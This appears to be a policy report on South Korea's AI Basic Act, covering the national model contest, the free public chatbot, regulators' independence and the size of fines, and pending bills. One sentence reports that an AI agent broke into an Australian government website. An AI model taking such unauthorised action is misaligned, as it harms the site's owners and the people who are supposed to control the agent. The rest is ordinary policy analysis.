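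AISI was also in an awkward position in the first round. Its parent laboratory, ETRI, was a member of NC AI's team, so AISI was helping to test the models of ETRI's competitors. NC AI lost, so there is no sign that the connection helped it, but a competitor that had failed a safety test would have had an obvious reason to complain.

### A free chatbot for 51 million people

The government also wants the whole population to use Korean models. Its "AI for All" project promises every resident a free chatbot without usage limits, along with an AI agent for public services. On 28 August 2026, MSIT chose three company groups, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, from six applicants to provide both.

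The service has not begun. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported on 2 December that the three versions were in final review. The companies had planned to offer a trial to a limited number of users from October, before the public launch.

Each group is building on something people already use. Kakao will put the service in KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app, and run it on LG's model as well as its own. KT will add it to the Daum search portal and internet television. SK Telecom wants to let people reach it by phone call or text message, which should help older users. The company also plans to issue 83 kinds of official certificate and explain people's medical records to them.

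These details come from ZDNet Korea's *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다* (2026), which also describes how the ministry chose the operators. The ministry awarded up to 50 points for access and plans for attracting users, 30 for quality, stability and security together, and 20 for the contribution to Korea's AI industry. Korean models must make up at least 50% of what an operator uses, and models from other Korean companies at least 30%. As reported, this rule would leave room for some foreign models. It also helped Motif. KT's group included Motif's models ten days after the ministry had cut the company from the contest.

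The rules ZDNet Korea reports include quotas for Korean models but no minimum safety result. *'모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은* (김미정, 2026) reports that the government and the three groups agreed to check security and system stability before the December launch, and that Bae told the companies to make the service safe and trustworthy. These checks can show whether the system withstands hackers and heavy traffic, but they would not necessarily show whether an agent sends someone's medical history to the wrong clinic.

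Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI) already knows how to test AI agents for safety from its joint exercise with Singapore, in which even the best agent often failed to meet the criteria. An assistant that reads health records and books appointments does similar work for far more people. Because the state funds these assistants, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) could require each operator to pass such a test before launch and after every major update, without waiting for parliament to change the law.

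The incentives currently favour growth. SK Telecom and Kakao each want 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million by the end of 2027. The three groups share 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs this year, and services with more users will get more GPUs, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from September. An operator that made its agent ask for confirmation before every payment, as Kim Myung-joo recommends, could lose computing power if the extra step drove some users away.

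Henry Haggard wrote the commentary *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) for the Korea Economic Institute of America, a Washington think tank. He calls the plan Seoul's most ambitious industrial bet in a generation. He argues that the government can provide access by deciding to, but that Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

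It is uncertain how many people will switch to Korea's public AI service. About 21 million of Korea's 23 million users of generative AI rely on free versions of foreign services, by the ministry's count. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reported that Bae told the cabinet the Korean service would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid ones. But the head of the Korean AI company 42Maru told ZDNet Korea in August that the models were not yet good enough to compete. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) also reported uncertainty over the cost of unlimited use, and the state will not start helping with running costs until 2027.

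President Lee Jae-myung cited national security as a reason for the project and said Koreans should manage their own data. He also suggested paying users a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. The dividend would give the government another reason to want heavy use of a service whose safety it is supposed to supervise.

### From LG and Naver into government

Bae, whose ministry oversees these projects, headed LG AI Research before becoming minister in July 2025. LG is one of the three teams left in the contest and supplies a model for the free chatbot. Ha Jung-woo led AI research at Naver until June 2025, when President Lee made Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI. A year later Ha moved to the National AI Strategy Committee, according to a headline in ZDNet Korea.

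The case for such appointments is strong because the field changes so quickly. A minister who has run a large AI laboratory knows what a training run costs and which benchmarks companies can game. That knowledge would also help with safety, since a developer would have more trouble passing off a vague set of tests as a thorough risk assessment to Bae than to a career official from another field.

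But the independence that Evans thought officials needed came largely from long careers in the civil service. Bae and Ha came from private companies and brought close industry ties. A former executive may have friends at the old firm, hope to work in the industry again, and unknowingly share its view of which risks matter. In 2024, while still at LG, Bae recommended only minimal rules to parliament, and now enforces the law it passed.

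The contest gives some evidence about favouritism, most of it reassuring. Naver, Ha's former employer, was the most prominent company to lose its place. LG won the first round but came only third in the second. The outside experts gave LG their highest marks in both rounds, which could suggest favouritism, but in the second round LG would still have beaten Motif by 0.8 points if the experts had scored the two equally. The ministry also discarded each team's highest and lowest expert scores, which limits how much one friendly judge can raise a team's result.

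Safety enforcement would test Bae's impartiality more than the contest does, because the contest has several judges, a numerical result and losing companies that can demand an explanation, as Motif did. If LG sent the ministry a weak risk assessment, officials would decide in private whether it was adequate, and no rival could object. The ministry checked 200 members of the public for conflicts of interest before letting them award a tenth of the points. Bae's past employment at LG is a much more serious conflict, and the simplest protection would be for someone else to decide any safety case involving LG and publish the decision.

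### Withdrawing GPUs as a sanction

Losing public GPUs would hurt a Korean developer far more than the Act's maximum fine of 30 million won. Choi Dong-won, a ministry official, valued the GPUs for each of the three remaining teams at about 40 billion won for six months, according to 안. That is more than 1,300 times the fine. The ministry mentioned around 1,000 GPUs. This was probably the number for each team, because splitting it among all three would imply an implausibly high rent of about 27,000 won (roughly $20) an hour per chip.

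Withdrawing support would also be easier than imposing a fine. Under the Act, MSIT can fine a developer for neglecting the safety duty only after the developer has ignored a corrective order. Under a support agreement, MSIT could ask the team to show that its model had passed a safety test before the next batch of chips arrived. The grace period for the Act's fines would not prevent this, and the courts would probably allow it if the condition were in writing from the start. Korean administrative law forbids agencies from attaching unrelated obligations to a benefit, but a safety test is clearly related to a model that the state is helping to train.

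The threat would be most serious for Upstage, a start-up that would struggle to replace the chips. LG and SK Telecom could afford to rent their own, but they would also lose the prestige of the contest and perhaps their chance of joining the frontier programme.

MSIT's threat to remove a developer becomes less credible with every round. MSIT could remove Naver and continue with the other four teams, but once only two remain, removing one would leave a single national model. If MSIT does put everything into one team, it will have no replacement for that team. The free chatbot further weakens the threat, because cutting off a developer could interrupt a service that millions of people use. The Korean state had the same problem with the chaebol before 1997.

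Threatening to take back GPUs also works only while a company still needs them. Once a team has trained a model and released its weights, taking back the GPUs has no effect on existing copies.

The sanction would not affect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, since they don't train their models on the Korean government's chips. Yet only foreign developers are likely to have models above the Act's compute threshold today, so the sanction would work best on the companies whose models are least likely to be dangerous.

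Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's supply of the memory chips used in AI, which foreign developers need. But holding back exports to enforce a safety rule would damage two of Korea's most important companies, and it is hard to believe any government would do that. More realistically, ministries could refuse to buy AI services from any developer, Korean or foreign, that did not let AISI test its models before release. Sales to the Korean government are probably a small part of these developers' revenue, but giving testers early access requires little of them, and several already give it to the American and British institutes.

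## The AI Basic Act's first year in force, 2026

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has spent the AI Basic Act's first year mostly giving advice. Its support desk received 461 online enquiries between 22 January 2026, when the Act took effect, and late September, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). There are no public reports of a corrective order or a fine.

| Activity under the Act | What is publicly known |
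|---|---|
| Online enquiries to the support desk | 461 by late September |
| Confirmations that a system is or isn't high-impact AI | No published count; requests opened on 22 January |
| Results filed under Article 32, the safety duty for the largest systems | No published count; the notice on how to file was still unfinished in late October |
| Investigations | No published count; the ministry promised to open them only in serious cases |
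| Corrective orders | No published count |
| Fines | No published count; almost certainly zero, because the ministry has suspended them |

Of the 461 enquiries, 212 concerned the duty to tell people about AI and label its output, and 117 concerned whether a system counts as high-impact. Labelling is confusing because a company that chooses a hidden, machine-readable mark must also tell users at least once in text or speech. Companies complain that this removes most of the benefit of a hidden mark.

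The desk has received fewer than three online enquiries per working day. Yet in a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready for the Act, according to Lee's assessment for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Some start-ups may be waiting to see whether anyone checks compliance.

*'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026), a column by a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, explains how a company that can't tell whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry to decide. The company must review the system itself, then submit descriptions of the product and its training data. The reply takes a long time, and the ministry can extend the deadline. An AI that corrects typing errors in job applications would probably not qualify as high-impact, but one that ranks the applicants might. A manager's signature is unlikely to change that if staff simply copy the ranking.

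The National Information Society Agency (NIA), which wrote the guideline on identifying high-impact AI, has eight people working on these rules. All eight also have other jobs, according to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* (최, 2026), a report from a parliamentary audit in October. The agency's plan puts this work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, NIA has the equivalent of two or three full-time staff for everything from nuclear plants to school assessment. NIA's president told parliament that the agency would consider hiring more people.

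The experience of another regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, suggests that AI companies often don't respond when Korean officials ask for changes without threatening a penalty. The commission runs a website, separate from the Act, where people report risks they find in generative AI. *생성형AI 위험 제보 387건...사업자 4곳 중 3곳은 '무응답'* (박, 2026) reports that the commission received 387 reports between January and September 2026 and forwarded 218 of them to companies, which answered 53. Foreign developers did not answer reports about sexual deepfakes, leaked personal data and the misuse of medicines.

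After consulting experts, the commission asked for an explanation and an improvement plan in six of the more serious cases. It recorded one reply. A company can fix a problem without replying, and some said they had done so, but the commission could confirm little about what they had changed. The AI Safety Institute, which wants to open its own public reporting portal in 2027, has no power to demand a reply either.

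### When the grace period ends

MSIT promised a grace period of at least one year, so it can end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry has announced neither an end date nor an extension. In late October, Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) still described the period as lasting at least a year. Because the promise sets only a minimum, the ministry can let the period continue without formally extending it.

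As 이 points out, the ministry suspended the penalties but left the duties in force. A frontier model developer that has done no assessments since January is therefore breaking the law, even if officials are unlikely to ask about it.

심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon Web Services praised the Act's first-year approach of putting guidance ahead of punishment. Amazon sells AI services in Korea and would have to comply with the Act, so its approval is not strong evidence that the public is well protected.

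Lee opposes an extension and would prefer to phase in enforcement, as the EU has done, with larger fines. Phasing would suit Article 32 well, because the ministry could start with the handful of developers whose models are large enough to fall under it and give small firms more time.

The ministry's own delays make enforcement harder. It published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact AI companies in March 2026 and one on Article 32 in July, but had issued neither in final form by late October. It would struggle to justify fining a developer for filing results incorrectly before it had specified how to file them. If the Article 32 notice is still missing in January, the ministry will have a good reason to continue the grace period.

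### The first amendment

Parliament first amended the Act on 30 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect, by merging nine bills into one. According to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025), the amendment gave a legal basis to a national AI research institute and to the presidential committee's new name, the National AI Strategy Committee. It also encouraged public bodies to adopt AI and supported access to AI for disabled people and other vulnerable groups. Most of the amendment took effect with the Act in January 2026.

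The remaining provisions took effect on 21 July 2026, along with a revised Enforcement Decree. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), another Hwawoo column, says these changes strengthened the promotional side of the Act, including support for AI in the public sector. Companies can now ask the state to confirm their AI products and services for public procurement. This procedure is separate from the similarly named one for high-impact AI.

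None of these changes strengthened the safety duties or the fines. The ministry could still make a safety test a condition of the procurement confirmation.

### Item 34 of the AI Action Plan

The National AI Strategy Committee, which has its legal basis in the Act, is also one of the Act's more prominent critics. In February 2026 it finalised an AI Action Plan with 99 tasks. In Item 34, the committee praises the Act's provisions on institutions and promotion but says that its regulatory provisions and the draft rules under them "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency", in Park's translation. Park sits on the committee and helped shape this item.

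The committee gave MSIT two jobs. The first is to overhaul the decree, notices and guidelines, which the ministry can do without a vote in parliament. The ministry should exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category, decide who is responsible after someone substantially changes a model, and reduce record-keeping requirements. It should also adjust the duties for open-weight models, whose developers often have no contact with the companies that use them.

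The second job is to prepare amendments to the Act. The amended Act would protect "affected persons" instead of "users", so job applicants would have some protection if a hiring system wrongly rejected them. It would also divide duties more clearly among the companies that develop, distribute and use AI.

These fixes are mostly sensible, and civil society groups had raised some of the same problems before the Act passed. But excluding general-purpose models from the high-impact rules would make Article 32 more important, since it would be their developers' main remaining safety duty. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, would fall under neither Article 32 nor the high-impact rules, however capable it was. Anyone who built a hiring service on that model would have duties only for the service.

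Park's summary of the committee's instructions includes nothing on raising the fines, changing the compute threshold or giving the AI Safety Institute access to unreleased models. The committee seems to use "enforceability" mainly to mean that companies can carry out the rules in practice.

MSIT has set up a task force to amend the Act. Park is unsure how much of Item 34 will survive in its bill, and would go further in some places. Park would let deployers assess AI's effects on people's rights, starting with public bodies only. Another law will require public bodies to do this from 28 February 2027.

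### Bills in parliament

Members of parliament proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). By 7 August, seven of them had gone to the science committee, and two were still in their public notice period. In late September the committee was still examining a bill on labelling, and there are no reports that any of the nine has become law.

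The most important bill for frontier AI comes from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real, and that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing dangerous models and cyber threats.

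That argument understates the value of Article 32. But the article's safety duty does not cover dangerous models below the compute threshold, and the bill would fix this by letting MSIT designate models based on their abilities instead.

The proposal's main weakness is that officials would struggle to get evidence about those abilities. The AI Safety Institute cannot demand an unreleased model, so the state would often learn of a danger only once the model was on sale. If the developer had published the weights, designation would come too late to recall the copies. The bill would work much better if the state also had the right to test models before release.

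On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues proposed a bill on AI agents. The bill would require companies to set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when the agent connects to outside systems. An AI travel agent, for example, might be allowed to read a customer's calendar and hold a seat on a flight but not to pay for it.

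Australia's government said OpenAI told it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026).

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, explained the difficulty with such rules at a forum in Seoul on 16 November, which 김 covered for ZDNet Korea. The damage may already be done if a person checks the agent's work only at the end, but there is little point in using an agent if a person has to approve every step. Jeong therefore wanted to separate actions that need prior approval from those an agent can take alone, and to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. Jeong also thought the Act said too little about compensation and how developers and operators should share liability.

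But Jeong warned against adding rules just because people expect a problem, and wanted each rule's social and economic effects assessed first. Parliament had passed the original Act without such an assessment.

Other bills would loosen the Act or extend it to new areas.

| Sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | No AI label for simple editing, such as colour correction |
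| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable marks; service companies add labels that people can see |
| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | A principle that companies may train AI on data that is not personal |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Security reviews and access controls before public bodies use AI |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | High-impact status for AI that strongly influences how employers place workers, assign tasks or manage staff |

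Lawmaker Kim Woo-young argues that fewer labels would reduce the burden on companies and help the industry. In 2024, Kim proposed requiring developers of high-risk foundation models to report their safety tests.

### Nineteen requests from big business

On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents many of the country's largest companies, said it had sent MSIT nineteen requests for changes to the Act. Busan Ilbo reported the main ones.

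The first concerns AI that companies build for their own staff. The Act is unclear about whether these companies are AI businesses with the same duties as a company selling a chatbot to the public. The question is harder for a chaebol whose affiliates share one system, because each affiliate is legally a separate company. The federation wants the law to treat such systems as internal, provided they are secure and not high-impact.

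The federation also wants each company's duties to depend on its role. It argues that a company that turns an ordinary office model into a high-impact service should manage the risks it has created. It has also asked for the definition of generative AI to be limited to systems intended to produce content such as text, pictures and video. The current wording could cover software that only calculates a score, which would then need a label.

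The federation's proposal on disclosure involves more of a trade-off. High-impact AI companies must publish what they do to manage risks. The federation says that much of this is sensitive technical information, so companies can publish very little of it, while businesses that buy the AI have no right to the details they need. The federation would replace publication with a duty on developers to give the information to their business customers. Those customers would be better informed, but journalists, researchers and people the system affects would know less than they do now.

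Pharmaceutical companies want the government to confirm that AI for early drug research, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic, is not high-impact. They also want a single office to give them the views of every ministry involved. Granting the requests on general office software and drug research would mostly remove paperwork, with little loss of safety.

The federation also asked MSIT to quickly issue the two missing notices, including the one on frontier safety. In August, the software association BSA had asked for the frontier safety notice to be delayed. The federation's members probably have less to fear from that notice, since none of their models is near the threshold.

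The exemption for internal AI needs careful drafting. At the November forum, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Kang said the Act's wording leaves room for the bank to argue that it is not an AI business, because it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. The bank might then have no duty to tell applicants that an AI had assessed them, and they would not know there was anything to challenge. The federation's request excludes high-impact AI, so it would not obviously help the bank, but the government would have to write that exception clearly.

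### What civil society wants

Korean civil society groups object that the Act does too little for people harmed by AI. Lee reports that they complain of ineffective thresholds and a lack of consequences for companies. The National Human Rights Commission has also warned that the decree's vagueness will create loopholes.

Grok, a model from the American company xAI, illustrates the groups' point. In January 2026 it could turn ordinary photos of people into sexual images. Lee writes that the Act would have required a label on these images, with a fine of at most 30 million won for leaving it off. A label does not help the person pictured. Since an amendment in October 2024, Korea's law on sexual crimes has allowed up to seven years in prison for making sexual deepfakes, even if the maker does not intend to distribute them. But this penalty mainly deters the people who make the images, and a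 developer can often prevent many more images by changing its model.

The groups' older demands for an independent regulator and a clear route to compensation remain unmet. The groups have made more progress on whom the law protects. The "affected persons" amendment in Item 34, which the committee backs, would answer one of their main complaints without requiring the government to create a new authority.

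On 24 August 2026 the government published non-binding national AI ethics principles. They consist of three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, including safety, accountability and transparency. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports that Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, said the principles were good to follow but that ignoring them brought no sanction. An industry official said developers had to do what the principles describe anyway. The government plans to add examples and checklists for particular sectors, which may be more useful to a hospital than general principles.

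### Should Korea slow down?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most powerful systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also supported a slowdown. Under Amodei's proposal, research would continue, but developers would go through outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reached a certain level of ability, according to the news agency Newsis in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'* (2026).

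Newsis pointed out that Korea already had a law with special duties for the most advanced AI. Article 32 of that law partly resembles Amodei's checkpoints, which depend on what a model can do and include outsiders in the testing. But Article 32 depends first on training compute, and the developer assesses its own model.

The proposal to slow AI development was awkward for Korea. In *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*, 정 (2026) argued that a country chasing the United States and China had no room to slow down, but that safety testing might become a new basis of competition. The article proposed "safe acceleration", which means improving both the performance of models and the means of controlling them at the same time.

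At a National AI Strategy Committee seminar on 1 October, Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, opposed a Korean slowdown in AI (iNews24, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*, 2026). Kim said AI was moving towards systems that improve themselves, and that holding back would make Korea's technological gap permanent and increase its dependence on foreign companies. Kim argued that Korea should first acquire self-improving AI, and then consider safeguards and a slower pace in line with the rest of the world.

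The first half of this argument is strong, because Upstage's models are well behind the frontier and slowing them would barely reduce the danger from the leading American systems. Upstage also has an obvious commercial interest, as one of the three teams left in the state's model contest.

The second half is much weaker. If self-improving AI is dangerous because people may lose control of it, a developer needs safeguards before building it. Korea could also require tests without slowing development much, because a company can keep training its next model while testers examine the current one.

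Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chair, said Korea had to acquire safe frontier AI capability because of its place in the global AI supply chain and its goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers. Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted Korea to develop its own ability to evaluate and control AI models while working with other countries. That ability could serve both sides of the debate, since a government that wants checkpoints needs people who can run the tests.

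Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the Act's two categories, high-impact AI and advanced AI defined by amount of computing, were inadequate for managing frontier models that are becoming more general and less predictable. The high-impact category is defined by use, such as hiring or medicine, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use.

The Australian government, by contrast, has announced plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies and to create a dedicated regulator, but it has not settled the details or the start date.

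Five days after the seminar, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that he had personally proposed the government's new multi-trillion-won programme to build frontier models. An opposition member, Park Jeong-ha, asked for records of who made the decision and where. Bae replied that the project was still at the ideas stage and that some meeting minutes were not ready, according to *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026).

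At the same hearing, Lee Ju-hee of the governing party asked whether the ministry was pressing only the accelerator. The ministry said it would announce AI safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

### The November committee meeting

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee held its third full meeting, the first with Ha as vice chair, and adopted a framework for future AI laws. Members of the current parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The Electronic Times reported that Ha wanted the AI Basic Act at the centre, so that companies could predict the rules and the public could feel safe.

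Under the framework, ministries should amend the Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. Defence and national security are an exception because the Act doesn't cover them. The committee also allowed for a separate law on AI data centres, where speed could help the industry compete.

For companies, the government will mainly clarify existing rules and avoid adding duties. It will legislate quickly if the misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with. This leaves room for a bill like Kim Sung-won's, but its sponsors would have to persuade ministries that the danger was already real, which could be very late for a threat such as an AI-assisted biological weapon. The framework guides ministries, but members of parliament can still pass stricter rules themselves.

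The committee also created seven task forces. One, directly under Ha, will prepare Korea for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the AI Action Plan. Another has until March 2027 to design a system for checking AI security and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres. The other five have goals such as collecting a trillion tokens of training data and testing Korean models on Korean chips.

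## Whether the planning tradition explains Korea's light sanctions

A developer that neglects the AI Basic Act's safety duty risks a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and only if it first ignores an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). Korea's history suggests that sanctions are light because governments used to planning industry gave AI rules to a ministry that promotes technology, and that ministry is reluctant to punish the companies it is trying to build up. If this explanation is right, Korean regulators with no role in promoting industry should be stricter, and other countries with a planning tradition should also have light sanctions for AI.

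Researchers have explained at least one Korean disaster in a similar way. In April 2014 the ferry Sewol sank and 304 people died. *The Legacies of State Corporatism in Korea* (2017) argues that the crucial cause was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. It traces the capture to state corporatism, a system in which the government managed industries through official business associations. The inspectors who checked ferries before they sailed worked for the shipping companies' own association. Other scholars blamed deregulation and privatisation, or corruption.

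### The nuclear regulator

Until 2011 the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology, a forerunner of MSIT, both regulated nuclear safety and promoted nuclear research. *Nuclear Regulatory Organization Changes in Korea* (Ryu, 2012) reports that members of parliament introduced three bills for a separate regulator between July 2009 and March 2010. Ryu worked at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which carries out inspections for the regulator. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Korea's president ordered the cabinet to create a separate regulator. Parliament passed the law on 29 June, and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission opened on 26 October.

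So Fukushima sped up a reform that Korean lawmakers had already proposed. The old arrangement was also less one-sided than it sounds, because a different ministry ran the nuclear power programme. Ryu writes that there was no dispute about the regulation of power plants, but the science ministry's own research and promotion work was controversial.

The 2011 law gave the commission protections that MSIT's AI officials lack. The prime minister can cancel an order from most agencies but could not cancel the commission's. Commissioners serve three-year terms, and the government can dismiss them only for reasons such as wrongdoing. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported in April 2012 that candidates must have been out of the nuclear industry for more than three years. Bae Kyung-hoon moved from LG's AI laboratory to head MSIT in July 2025, so a similar rule for AI would have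 kept him out of safety decisions until 2028.

The new commission faced its first crisis within four months. On 9 February 2012 Kori 1, the country's oldest reactor, lost its outside power supply during a test. One emergency generator failed to start, and the other was out of service for maintenance. The plant's manager decided not to tell the commission, which learned of the blackout more than a month later. It then ordered the reactor to shut down and sent in inspectors. A second scandal that year involved falsified safety test reports for reactor parts. *Corruption in South Korea's Nuclear Power Industry* blames both scandals on close ties between the state and a few large companies, and on officials who retired into jobs in the industry.

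Those ties outlasted the reform. In 2020 some of the commission's expert advisers were still doing research for the company that runs the reactors, according to Moon's *Original Plan for Monitoring and Regulation by Nuclear Safety and Security Commission* (2020). A study by Philip Andrews-Speed of the National University of Singapore, summarised by the anti-nuclear group WISE International (2020), found that Korea had only partly solved the problems behind the scandals.

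In 2022 Lee Byung-ryeong, a sitting commissioner, also called the commission biased and said it was failing as a regulator, according to Asia Economy's *Internal Criticism within Wonanwi over 'Independence Controversy'*. Lee had led the state project to develop a Korean reactor and wanted nuclear power experts to make up the commission, so he may well have meant that it was too hard on the industry.

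By 2018 the commission had 764 employees and a budget of $158 million, according to NRDC, an American environmental group whose former researcher had just become the commission's chair. By contrast, the public agency that decides which AI systems are high-impact has eight people doing that work, all of them part-time.

The nuclear commission's main power is also much stronger than a fine, because a reactor can't run without its permission and an idle reactor loses money every day. But the commission could not use that power over the blackout at Kori 1 until it knew about the blackout. Korea's AI Safety Institute similarly can't act on problems in unreleased models that it doesn't know about.

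### The privacy regulator

Korea's privacy regulator is better evidence that a separate body can be strict. Until August 2020, the interior ministry and the communications regulator did most of the privacy law enforcement. Parliament then moved their powers to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) and made it an independent agency.

The European Union had given Korea a commercial reason to strengthen its privacy regulator. Under EU law, personal data can flow freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately, and the Commission considers whether an independent authority enforces the rules. Korea received that finding in December 2021, which helped Korean companies with European customers. Korean AI companies gain nothing comparable from a stricter safety regulator, because MSIT's dual role doesn't close any foreign market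 to them.

The commission's best-known cases show how quickly its fines have grown.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterLab | April 2021 | 103.3 million won | Misuse of personal data in the chatbot Lee Luda |
| Google and Meta | 2022 | About 100 billion won together | Collecting data for advertising without proper consent |
| Kakao Pay case | January 2025 | 8.3 billion won | Sending 40 million users' data to Alipay |
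| SK Telecom | August 2025 | 134.8 billion won | Leak affecting 23.2 million users |
| Coupang | June 2026 | 624.7 billion won | Leak affecting about 37.5 million users, and collecting data without consent |
| KT | Summer 2026 | 54.0 billion won | Leak through unauthorised mobile base stations |

ScatterLab was the first AI company that the commission punished for indiscriminate use of personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The commission found eight violations. ScatterLab was only a start-up, but its fine was more than three times the maximum under the AI Basic Act.

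In the Kakao Pay case, the commission also ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to destroy an AI model. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, Alipay had used the Korean customers' data without their consent to build a scoring system for Apple. Such an order could hurt a frontier developer more than almost any fine, since it would have to pay to train the model again.

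One part of the Korean state punished SK Telecom and KT severely while another was backing them. The commission's fine against SK Telecom was a record at the time (Asia Economy, *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW*, 2025), and it came in the same month that MSIT chose the company for the state's AI model contest. According to PIPC (2026), the commission also fined KT in the summer of 2026 and decided to accuse it of obstructing the investigation. That August, MSIT picked KT to help run the free national chatbot.

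Coupang is a Seattle-based online retailer whose customers are mostly in Korea. Its fine nearly equalled its 2025 operating profit, according to Lee's *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine* (2026). The commission could have imposed a larger fine, though two Asia Economy articles give different legal maximums: 1.36 trillion won in *37.5 Million Data Leaked* and up to 960 billion in *Coupang Fined Record 624.9 Billion Won*. The courts may still reduce the largest fines, because SK Telecom sued in January 2026 and Coupang has said it will too.

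### Why the privacy fines are so much larger

The AI Basic Act has only one of the two main kinds of administrative fine in Korean law. This is the *gwataeryo*, a fixed, usually modest penalty for breaking an administrative duty. The other kind, the *gwajinggeum*, is a surcharge that can rise with a company's sales.

The privacy commission uses both surcharges and fixed penalties, sometimes in the same case. It imposed a surcharge of 134.791 billion won and a fixed penalty of 9.6 million won on SK Telecom, and a surcharge of 624.681 billion won and a fixed penalty of 16.8 million won on Coupang. Both fixed penalties are below the AI Basic Act's maximum. For the same conduct, the same commissioners imposed surcharges more than ten thousand times as large as the fixed penalties, because parliament had given them both powers. If parliament moved enforcement of the AI Basic Act to an independent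 agency and changed nothing else, that agency could fine a developer no more than MSIT can.

Independence may still have helped the commission get its powers. Asia Economy's *Increased Penalties for Violating Companies Reflect Overseas Cases* reports that in March 2021 the commission's chair publicly defended a plan to base fines on 3% of a company's total sales, citing similar laws in Korea and abroad. Parliament adopted the change in 2023. MSIT, by contrast, has promised the "minimum necessary regulation" of AI. An agency that mainly enforces rules has much more reason to ask for larger fines than a ministry with a dozen AI programmes to run.

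The data leaks at SK Telecom and Coupang made it easier for parliament to agree on higher penalties. Lawmakers raised the maximum to 10% of sales for large breaches, starting in September 2026. At least one of the two leaks probably affected most Korean adults, and no AI accident has yet affected so many Koreans so directly.

The privacy commission (PIPC) also does more than enforce. Its news page lists its help with "data use for innovation" alongside the Coupang fine. MSIT led the investigation that established how many people the Coupang breach affected. So an agency can do some promotion and still punish companies, and MSIT can examine a large company closely under pressure from the law and public anger.

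Korea's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, is even harder to reconcile with the historical explanation. It began in 1981 as part of the Economic Planning Board, the ministry that wrote the five-year plans, and became a separate agency in 1994. In 2021 it fined Google more than 200 billion won for using its contracts with phone makers to block rival operating systems. That year parliament also amended the telecoms law so that Google and Apple could not force app makers to use their payment systems. Park sees this strict payment law and the AI Basic Act, with its light sanctions, as products of the same habit of extending telecoms regulation to new industries.

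The planning tradition may have influenced the AI fine through habit. The officials and agencies that prepared the AI Basic Act were used to framework acts, whose penalties, if any, tend to be small and fixed. They may have set the maximum fine at 30 million won mainly because that is a normal amount for such a law. There is no public record of anyone calculating what fine would deter a frontier developer.

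### Seven AI laws compared

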